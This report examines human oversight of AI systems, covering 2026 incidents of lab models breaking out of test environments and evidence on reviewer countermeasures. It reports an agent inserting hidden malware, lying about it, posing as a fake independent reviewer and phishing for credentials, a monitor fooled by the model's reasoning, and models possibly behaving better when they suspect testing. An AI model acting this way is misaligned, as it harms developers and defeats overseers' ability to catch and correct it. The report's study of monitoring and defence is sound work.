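OpenAI discovered the access at least a month after it happened, a delay that better monitoring might have shortened. The company then knew about it for between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August it found out, before the government did. Shortening this second delay would have required, instead of better monitoring, a named person with a duty to notify the government and a deadline that started when staff first had good reason to suspect a breach. OpenAI has admitted that its response was too weak, but the admission does not show whether the company lacked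 such a rule or ignored one.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. It could reach only two of the three at first, and neither had detected the intrusion. Organisations that have not detected an intrusion cannot fix the vulnerability or check what they have lost until someone tells them. Casar had also asked for the protocols that govern when Anthropic must tell its leadership, the government and those affected, and he lists this among the questions the company did not fully answer. Three days is much better than OpenAI's record, but it is a single case, and it came after a competitor's disclosure had already drawn attention to the problem.

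### The maintainer who refused

A human check did work during AISI's test, and the person who made the decision had no connection with the institute. One agent wrongly concluded that it could reach its target by taking over myNetwork, an open-source network scanner, and submitted a change containing hidden malware. The change could enter the program only if the maintainer, the developer who looks after the project, accepted it.

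Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, saw the change first. He had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to contribute to, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*. He posted a public warning. The agent denied it, edited the code to look harmless and urged the maintainer to accept the change. "I don't think your warning is fair," it wrote, as quoted in Constantin (2026), *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. It then used a second account to pose as an independent user who had reviewed the code and approved of it.

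SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Demir began to doubt his own conclusion after both accounts answered him. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then closed the request for security reasons.

Later reporting shows that two people shared the work of catching the code and refusing it, though AISI's summary credits the maintainer with both. Demir noticed the fault and could prove it, but he had no power over the project. The maintainer could close the request without anyone's permission and had enough expertise to confirm Demir's finding. The maintainer also hadn't asked for the change and had no stake in the agent completing its task, so could refuse it without losing anything, unlike a programmer answering a coding agent's permission prompts.

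Demir also had a test whose result did not depend on anything the agent claimed. Without it, he would have had to weigh his own reading of the code against the word of two confident strangers. Anthropic's new automated monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, did worse in a comparable position. Anthropic ran it on the records of the July incidents and found that it would have missed the malicious package, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

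We cannot tell from one success how often this would happen. Nobody had assigned Demir to look at the project, and without his warning the maintainer might have accepted the change. The agent also sent emails with malicious downloads to try to steal login details, so that it could accept the change itself. If that had worked, the maintainer's authority to refuse would have made no difference. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

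### What the laboratories changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own, until it had new controls in place. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed. The lasting value of these pauses depends on what the company changed during them. Some changes gave a person or a program the power to stop a test, while others only added someone to observe it.

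| Change | Who can now stop or refuse something |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's live classifier | Software, which blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Anthropic's rules for outside testers | The tester's monitor, which must end a run that leaves its scope |
| AISI's rule that internet access needs a justification | Whoever judges the justification, whom AISI does not name |
| METR's access to Anthropic's records and staff | Nobody new |

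The live classifier is the clearest transfer of authority to software. It puts people on the loop, since they hear about an escape attempt after the software has blocked it. Anthropic tested its live monitors on the recorded incidents and reports that they catch such behaviour reliably. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. The results are useful, but Anthropic, like Uber with its revised software, built the live monitors after it knew what had gone wrong, so an incident of a new kind would be a harder test.

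Anthropic's rules for outside testers also assign them several jobs that its July account had left open. Before a run, testers must try to break out of their own environment, under close human supervision and without internet access. They must also confirm that the challenge has a solution, and they must monitor the run continuously. The instructions must list what is in scope and state limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions. The rules require the network settings to be verified before every evaluation, but they do not say who must sign off the check or who must inform an organisation if a model breaks into its systems. Anthropic asked testers to commit to these practices. It has not reported how many runs a monitor has since stopped, or how many it stopped by mistake.

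Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The move was part of an effort that began in April, rather than a response to the incidents, and most of the teams had met their targets by early summer. The company admits that the work did not cover evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". A large security effort can miss an area like this if nobody includes it in the plan.

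Anthropic is also making it harder for some of its reviewers to overrule automated monitors. It trains models on large numbers of practice tasks, and the monitors flag tasks that a model could pass by cheating. People then decide whether each flag is justified. By spring 2026 the company was producing tasks faster than it could vet them, and it found that reviewers had dismissed some valid flags as false alarms, leaving faulty tasks in training. Anthropic suspects that such faults contributed to the July incidents and is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The change will help if most dismissed flags were valid, but it will mainly delay sound tasks if most were false alarms. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to determine which is the case.

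### Outside evaluators

In September Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Two METR publications show how much the terms matter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic used neither right, and METR expected different terms in future.

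METR had far more access for an 11-week study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. This time the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had occurred. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable for this subject, though also convenient for a company with competitors. It would be a much less convincing reason to withhold who had been watching a test.

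For its separate investigation of the break-ins, METR has an initial eight weeks, wide access to records, and permission for employees to share confidential information with it. Anthropic has described a right to look and ask questions, not a power to halt a test. METR is therefore an additional observer, though with better access than the public. Its involvement has already had one benefit. An outside review gives a company good reason to check that its records are complete, and Anthropic found the January break-in while preparing records for METR.

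OpenAI has proposed safety cases, which are also used in other industries. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It gives someone authority only if work cannot start until that person accepts the case, and if they are free to reject it. Otherwise it is just more thorough paperwork, like Cigna's signed denials.

None of these organisations appears to have shown by December 2026 that its people now notice or stop more incidents than before. The best figures measure the models' behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the environment in 39%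 of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%. This large improvement on Anthropic's own test may reduce the number of incidents that people have to catch. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than earlier models that it was being tested, so some of the fall may come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test.

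## Which countermeasures have evidence behind them

The AI laboratories changed their tests in 2026 but did not show that anyone now catches more incidents. Many organisations that redesign a human check also don't show that the new version catches more. Researchers have tested some remedies properly, though often in other kinds of work.

Field measurements record what people do in their real jobs, but other things may change at the same time. A randomised trial avoids that problem by assigning people to arrangements at random. Laboratory experiments also control the conditions, but participants usually have little to lose if they miss something. An expert proposal may be sensible and still fail in practice.

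| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Best evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides how many radiologists read an image | Experts spend time where there is little to find | Randomised trial with 105,934 women | One screening programme, one make of software |
| A rule that the cockpit computer outranks the controller | Unclear boundary | Simulations and radar records | No matching figures from before the rule |
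| A classifier screens an agent's actions | Approval fatigue | The vendor's test on 1,053 people | No comparison with careful approvers |
| Planted faults | Rare faults, and reviewers whom nobody tests | Field measurement for testing reviewers, laboratory experiments for improving them | Reviewers may learn to spot the plants |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Automation bias | Laboratory experiment in favour, randomised trial of physicians against | May depend on how well the person can judge the case |
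| Explanations of the AI's answer | Automation bias | Laboratory experiments with mixed results | Help mainly when they are quick to check |
| Critiques by another AI | Limited reviewer competence | Laboratory experiments | False objections, and faults spread across an answer |
| A second reviewer | One person's misses | Field measurement with mixed results | The second often relies on the first |
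| Training juniors to object and seniors to listen | Warnings that nobody acts on | Field comparison of hospitals | Not randomised, and not tested on AI review |
| Breaks | Vigilance decrement | Simulated task, with no effect on detection | Lasted only an hour |
| Rotation and unaided practice | Fatigue and deskilling | Expert proposal | Untested on people who oversee agents |
| A more varied reviewing screen | Boredom | Field study of eight people | Did not measure errors caught |

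### Planting false threats in baggage

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of thousands of bags and almost never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), software that adds false threats to the images. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of results from one European airport, where it worked like this:

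1. The software merged a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other banned object into the image of a passenger's bag. It aimed to do this for 2.9% of bags.
2. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button, and the machine immediately showed whether the threat was false.
3. If it was false, the screener checked the same bag again without it. If it was not, staff searched the bag or tested it for traces of explosives.
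4. The system recorded each false threat as a hit or a miss.

The false threat exists only on the screen, so missing one puts nobody in danger, but it can have consequences for the screener. European rules require further training for screeners who score below a set threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

Besides testing screeners, TIP makes threats less rare, which matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target (the prevalence) from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when prevalence is low, people become less willing to report a target and decide sooner that there is none. They also look at fewer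 objects in each image. Their false alarms fall along with their hits, so part of the change is that they raise alarms less readily.

Low prevalence can affect even a fresh reviewer, unlike the vigilance decrement, which sets in as a person keeps watching. This is another reason to expect a lower hit rate as an AI system improves and its errors become rarer.

### What the false threats measure

The 728 screeners in the airport study saw almost 1.2 million false threats. A handful is too few to judge one screener, because some threats are much harder to see than others. Buser and colleagues calculated how many each screener must see before the scores reflect real differences between screeners rather than luck.

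About 100 false threats were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. That is adequate for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the usual advice is a reliability of at least 0.8. Reaching that level required 159 false threats in the first half-year and 324 in the last. The number grew because average scores rose and screeners differed less. They may have become better at finding threats or begun to recognise the images.

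The airport also ran covert tests, in which auditors tried to take real banned objects through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of them. A TIP score one standard deviation higher went with about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would take an average screener from 79% to roughly 85%. This is good evidence that the scores measure something useful. But screeners caught a larger share of false threats than of real objects, so a screener who scores 90% would not necessarily find 90% of real threats.

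The study cannot show whether TIP makes screeners better, because every screener at the airport worked with it. Laboratory evidence is only mildly encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. TIP is also weaker than Wolfe's bursts because it spreads false threats thinly. Researchers who study rare targets treat 2% as low prevalence, and 2.9% is not much higher.

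Rewards may help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets carried larger rewards than others, but how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than reward.

### Planting faults in AI work

The airport evidence gives much stronger support for using planted faults to test reviewers than for using them to improve reviewers' performance. An organisation that reviews AI work could use planted faults as a test too, as Anthropic did when it showed dangerous commands to paid testers, but the organisation would face some problems that an airport does not.

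The first is volume. If 2.9% of bags contain a false threat, a screener sees 100 of them in about 3,400 bags. A claims reviewer might handle that many cases in a few months, but a programmer who reviews 40 code changes a month would need about seven years. A smaller sample gives an imprecise estimate. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted faults, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Where volume is low, it makes more sense to measure a whole team, or to test people in separate sessions with many planted faults.

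Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted test items. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images with projected threats. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, either because the object was badly placed or aligned or because the scene made no sense, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it projected the threat onto a bag.

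Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might look for these oddities instead of weapons, though they did not measure whether anyone did. Reviewers of AI work could do the same. An engineer who plants bugs by hand will probably make different mistakes from the model's, and reviewers who share an office will soon tell each other what they have spotted. It is safer to reuse real AI faults that earlier reviewers missed, and to replace them regularly. The organisation should also compare each team's score on planted faults with the share of real faults it caught, as the airport did with covert tests. If only the score on planted faults rises, reviewers are probably learning to recognise those faults.

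Immediate feedback also has a drawback. Buser and colleagues caution that screeners who encounter threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it projected nothing. A reviewer who is told that a suspected error was not planted could likewise drop a well-founded suspicion. Delaying the feedback until the reviewer has finished the case would avoid this.

A reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything, so the organisation also has to include sound work that experts have already checked, and count how much of it the reviewer rejects. The airport could not measure wrongful rejections because its system only counted all the real bags that screeners had rejected, many of which contained forbidden liquids or unseparated electronics. An organisation that plants faults in software or insurance claims also needs a way to remove them automatically afterwards,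 because unlike a picture of a bomb, they could do harm if they got through.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Planting faults in the AI's work shows what a reviewer catches, but not whether the reviewer and the AI together do better than the AI alone, since the reviewer may also make good answers worse.

The broadest evidence on this is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports results in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

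| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with an AI than without one, but when the AI was stronger than the person, adding the person made the result worse. Combining the two also reduced performance on decision tasks, which make up most human review, and worked significantly better when the task was to create something.

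These results suggest that reviewers who are better than the system at a task can tell fairly well when to follow it, while weaker reviewers overrule good answers and accept bad ones. As AI systems improve, more reviewers will be worse than the system at the task, and they will make these mistakes unless their organisation gives them evidence the system doesn't have.

Human review may still be useful despite this average. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways oversight can reduce harm: a person can take over when the system fails, detect and override individual errors, or work with the system so that together they outperform either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues tested the third, which is the most demanding. Their measures also mostly weight all mistakes equally, which undervalues a reviewer who prevents rare disasters.

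Later studies mostly fit the pattern. In the trial of difficult written cases, GPT-4 alone did better than physicians who could consult it. The Swedish mammography trial had a much better result, but its AI also determined whether one or two radiologists read each case, rather than only showing them its answer. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show whether the combination did better than both the radiologists alone and the AI alone.

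### Explanations and direct answers

The evidence is disappointing for the common proposal that the AI explain its answer so that the reviewer can see where it went wrong. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* cites several experiments for its conclusion that explanations do not reliably match people's trust to how trustworthy the system is. Vaccaro and colleagues did not find that experiments with explanations had significantly better results than those without. Mitchell and colleagues add that an explanation can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust.

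Explanations can reduce overreliance when following one is easier than doing the task unaided and when people have a good reason to check, according to an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Spatola (2026) cites the analysis in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*.

A maze illustrates the first condition. Finding the way out may take minutes, but if the AI draws its route on the maze, anyone can see in seconds whether the line crosses a wall. A written argument for a diagnosis cannot be checked so quickly. Before paying for explanations, an organisation should time competent people as they check answers with and without them, and count the errors they catch. If explanations don't make checking faster, most reviewers will skip it.

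The form of the AI's help may matter as much as any explanation. Spatola reports that systems giving direct answers led to greater reliance over time than systems that supported people's own deliberation. When the direct-answer systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were less able to detect even obvious errors.

If this holds up, a short trial of an AI tool could be badly misleading. The work would go faster, the early answers would be good, and the loss of vigilance would appear only after the trial had ended. Spatola's article gives no figures, so it is unclear how large the loss was or how long it took to develop. Even so, it would take little effort to follow his recommendation and test whether people can detect failures after weeks of use, not only at the start.

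### When a second reviewer adds something

A second reviewer may find faults that the first missed, provided the second actually checks the work. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of faults. Out of 1,000 faults, the first misses 200. If the second judges independently, they miss 20% of those 200, which leaves 40, or 4% of the total.

Now suppose that the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision in half of the cases. Of the 200 faults that the first missed, the second passes 100 without examining them and misses 20 of the other 100. Both reviewers therefore miss 120 faults, or 12% of the total.

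| How often the second reviewer copies the first | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| Never | 4% |
| In half the cases | 12% |
| Always | 20% |

Reviewers can miss the same faults even when they don't copy each other. Suppose each reviewer misses 5% of easy faults and 35% of hard ones, and half the faults are of each kind. Each reviewer then misses 20% overall, but together they miss about 6%, rather than the 4% expected if their misses were independent, because both are more likely to miss the hard faults. Reviewers with different training or different evidence help more than two people with the same background, and two AI reviewers built on the same model probably miss many of the same faults.

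Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines, but the second check is often not independent of the first. Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers follow nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses (*Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, 2021). The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, but the two nurses checked independently for only 36 (1%). In more than 90%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by saying what the dose should be.

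The mandatory checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors. This is weak evidence against double-checking in general, because nearly every dose that required a check got one of some kind, so there were few unchecked doses to compare. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check without being required to. Those nurses may have been more careful in general, or they may have chosen cases where they had doubts.

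Having two people search together does not seem to solve the problem either, as it was one of the six remedies that failed in Wolfe's laboratory. An organisation that pays for a second reviewer should therefore hide the first reviewer's conclusion until the second has recorded their own. It can check whether this works by planting faults that the first reviewer appears to have approved and counting how often the second objects.

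### Getting an objection heard

A second person also adds nothing if they notice the fault but nobody acts on it. In December 1978 a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. Other crew members mentioned that fuel was running low, but they did not insist, and he did not respond in time. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

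Airlines responded to accidents like this with crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to use the knowledge of everyone on board. Junior members practise stating a concern plainly and repeating it if they get no answer. Captains practise asking for objections and dealing with them before they continue. At Überlingen, the copilot who correctly read the collision warning raised it twice, so the main failure was that the crew didn't listen.

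In *Team Training in the Skies* (2001), Salas, Burke and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of crew resource management (CRM) training. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, but the studies could not establish an effect on safety. Airline crashes are so rare that a study would need many years to detect a change in their rate.

In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (2010), Neily, Mills and colleagues compared American veterans' hospitals that had adopted training based on crew resource management with others that had not yet adopted it. Surgical deaths fell by 18% in the 74 trained hospitals and by 7% in the 34 others. The comparison was not randomised, and the programme also included briefings and checklists, so encouraging staff to speak up may not account for the whole difference. The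 study is still among the better evidence for any of these countermeasures because it measured deaths in working hospitals.

Crew resource management (CRM) helps people raise concerns with those in authority but does little to help them notice problems. It would suit a case like OpenAI's, where a team saw models communicating without authorisation and nobody escalated it. It would not have helped the programmers who were confident in code with a silent defect, because they had no objection to raise. No trial appears to have tested CRM on teams that review AI work.

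### Proposals for people who oversee agents

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim than that people are unreliable reviewers. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because a person who spends long periods supervising agents loses the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires. They propose several remedies for employers:

- **Breaks and shifts**, so that nobody supervises for too long.
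- **Rotation** between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI.
- **Regular practice** at the underlying work without AI.
- **Planted errors**, with a break, a rotation or retraining for people who miss them.
- **Separate roles**, so that the person who approves an output does not benefit from its approval.

They also suggest tracking behaviour, such as whether reviewers spend less time on each case while approving just as many. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure.

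Their article is a position paper and reports no new experiment. The claim fits some evidence from other studies. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, and the Polish endoscopists found fewer growths when working without AI after its use had become routine. But the Norwegian study of colonoscopy found no significant decline, and the programmers who looked for silent defects got better in their second round, after seeing their scores. It is therefore more defensible to say that long supervision without feedback or practice can degrade people than to say that oversight itself does.

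The evidence for breaks is weaker than one would expect. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, airport screeners did a simulated baggage task for 60 minutes. One group took ten-minute breaks after 20 minutes of screening and the other worked straight through. Performance did not decline in either group or differ between them, but the breaks reduced distress. European rules limit continuous screening of cabin baggage to 20 minutes. A separate evaluation suggested that 30 to 40 minutes is feasible if officers can stop when their concentration fades, according to the *News & Newsletter* of CASRA, a Swiss centre for security research.

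This seems to contradict Mackworth's experiment, in which people watching a dial got worse at it after half an hour. But screeners have to decide about every bag, while Mackworth's watchers had nothing to do most of the time. Someone who monitors an agent for hours is probably more like the watchers. Reducing distress is reason enough for breaks, but an employer should not count on breaks to help reviewers catch more errors.

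Rotation and unaided practice plausibly help, but there is little direct evidence that they do. The Swedish radiologists who alternated between reading with and without AI showed no sign of losing skill, but the trial did not compare them with colleagues who always had the AI. Mitchell and colleagues point out that planted errors and separate roles do not depend on a tired reviewer's judgement in the moment, so they can keep working after that judgement has declined.

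*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, October 2026) examines what oversight is like for the people who do it. The researchers followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The researchers attended weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

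The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and they could not tell whether their comments changed anything. In week 9 the researchers changed the reviewing screen so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' comments. The tutors particularly liked being able to filter and share conversations. Nearly all reported a greater sense of mastery, but most still doubted that their work had much effect.

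The results are only suggestive, because just eight people took part and they used the new screen for about three weeks. The results also concern how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. The filter made the task less dull by letting tutors choose conversations that interested them, but a serious error may be in a dull conversation that nobody chooses. An employer who adopts such a filter should still assign part of each reviewer's work at random.

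The study also found that tutors gave the assistant contradictory feedback, a problem no screen could fix. The tutors noticed this and asked what the assistant was supposed to do. Faas and colleagues conclude that someone in charge has to set that standard. Until then, nobody can measure how many errors the reviewers miss, because the reviewers do not agree on what counts as an error.
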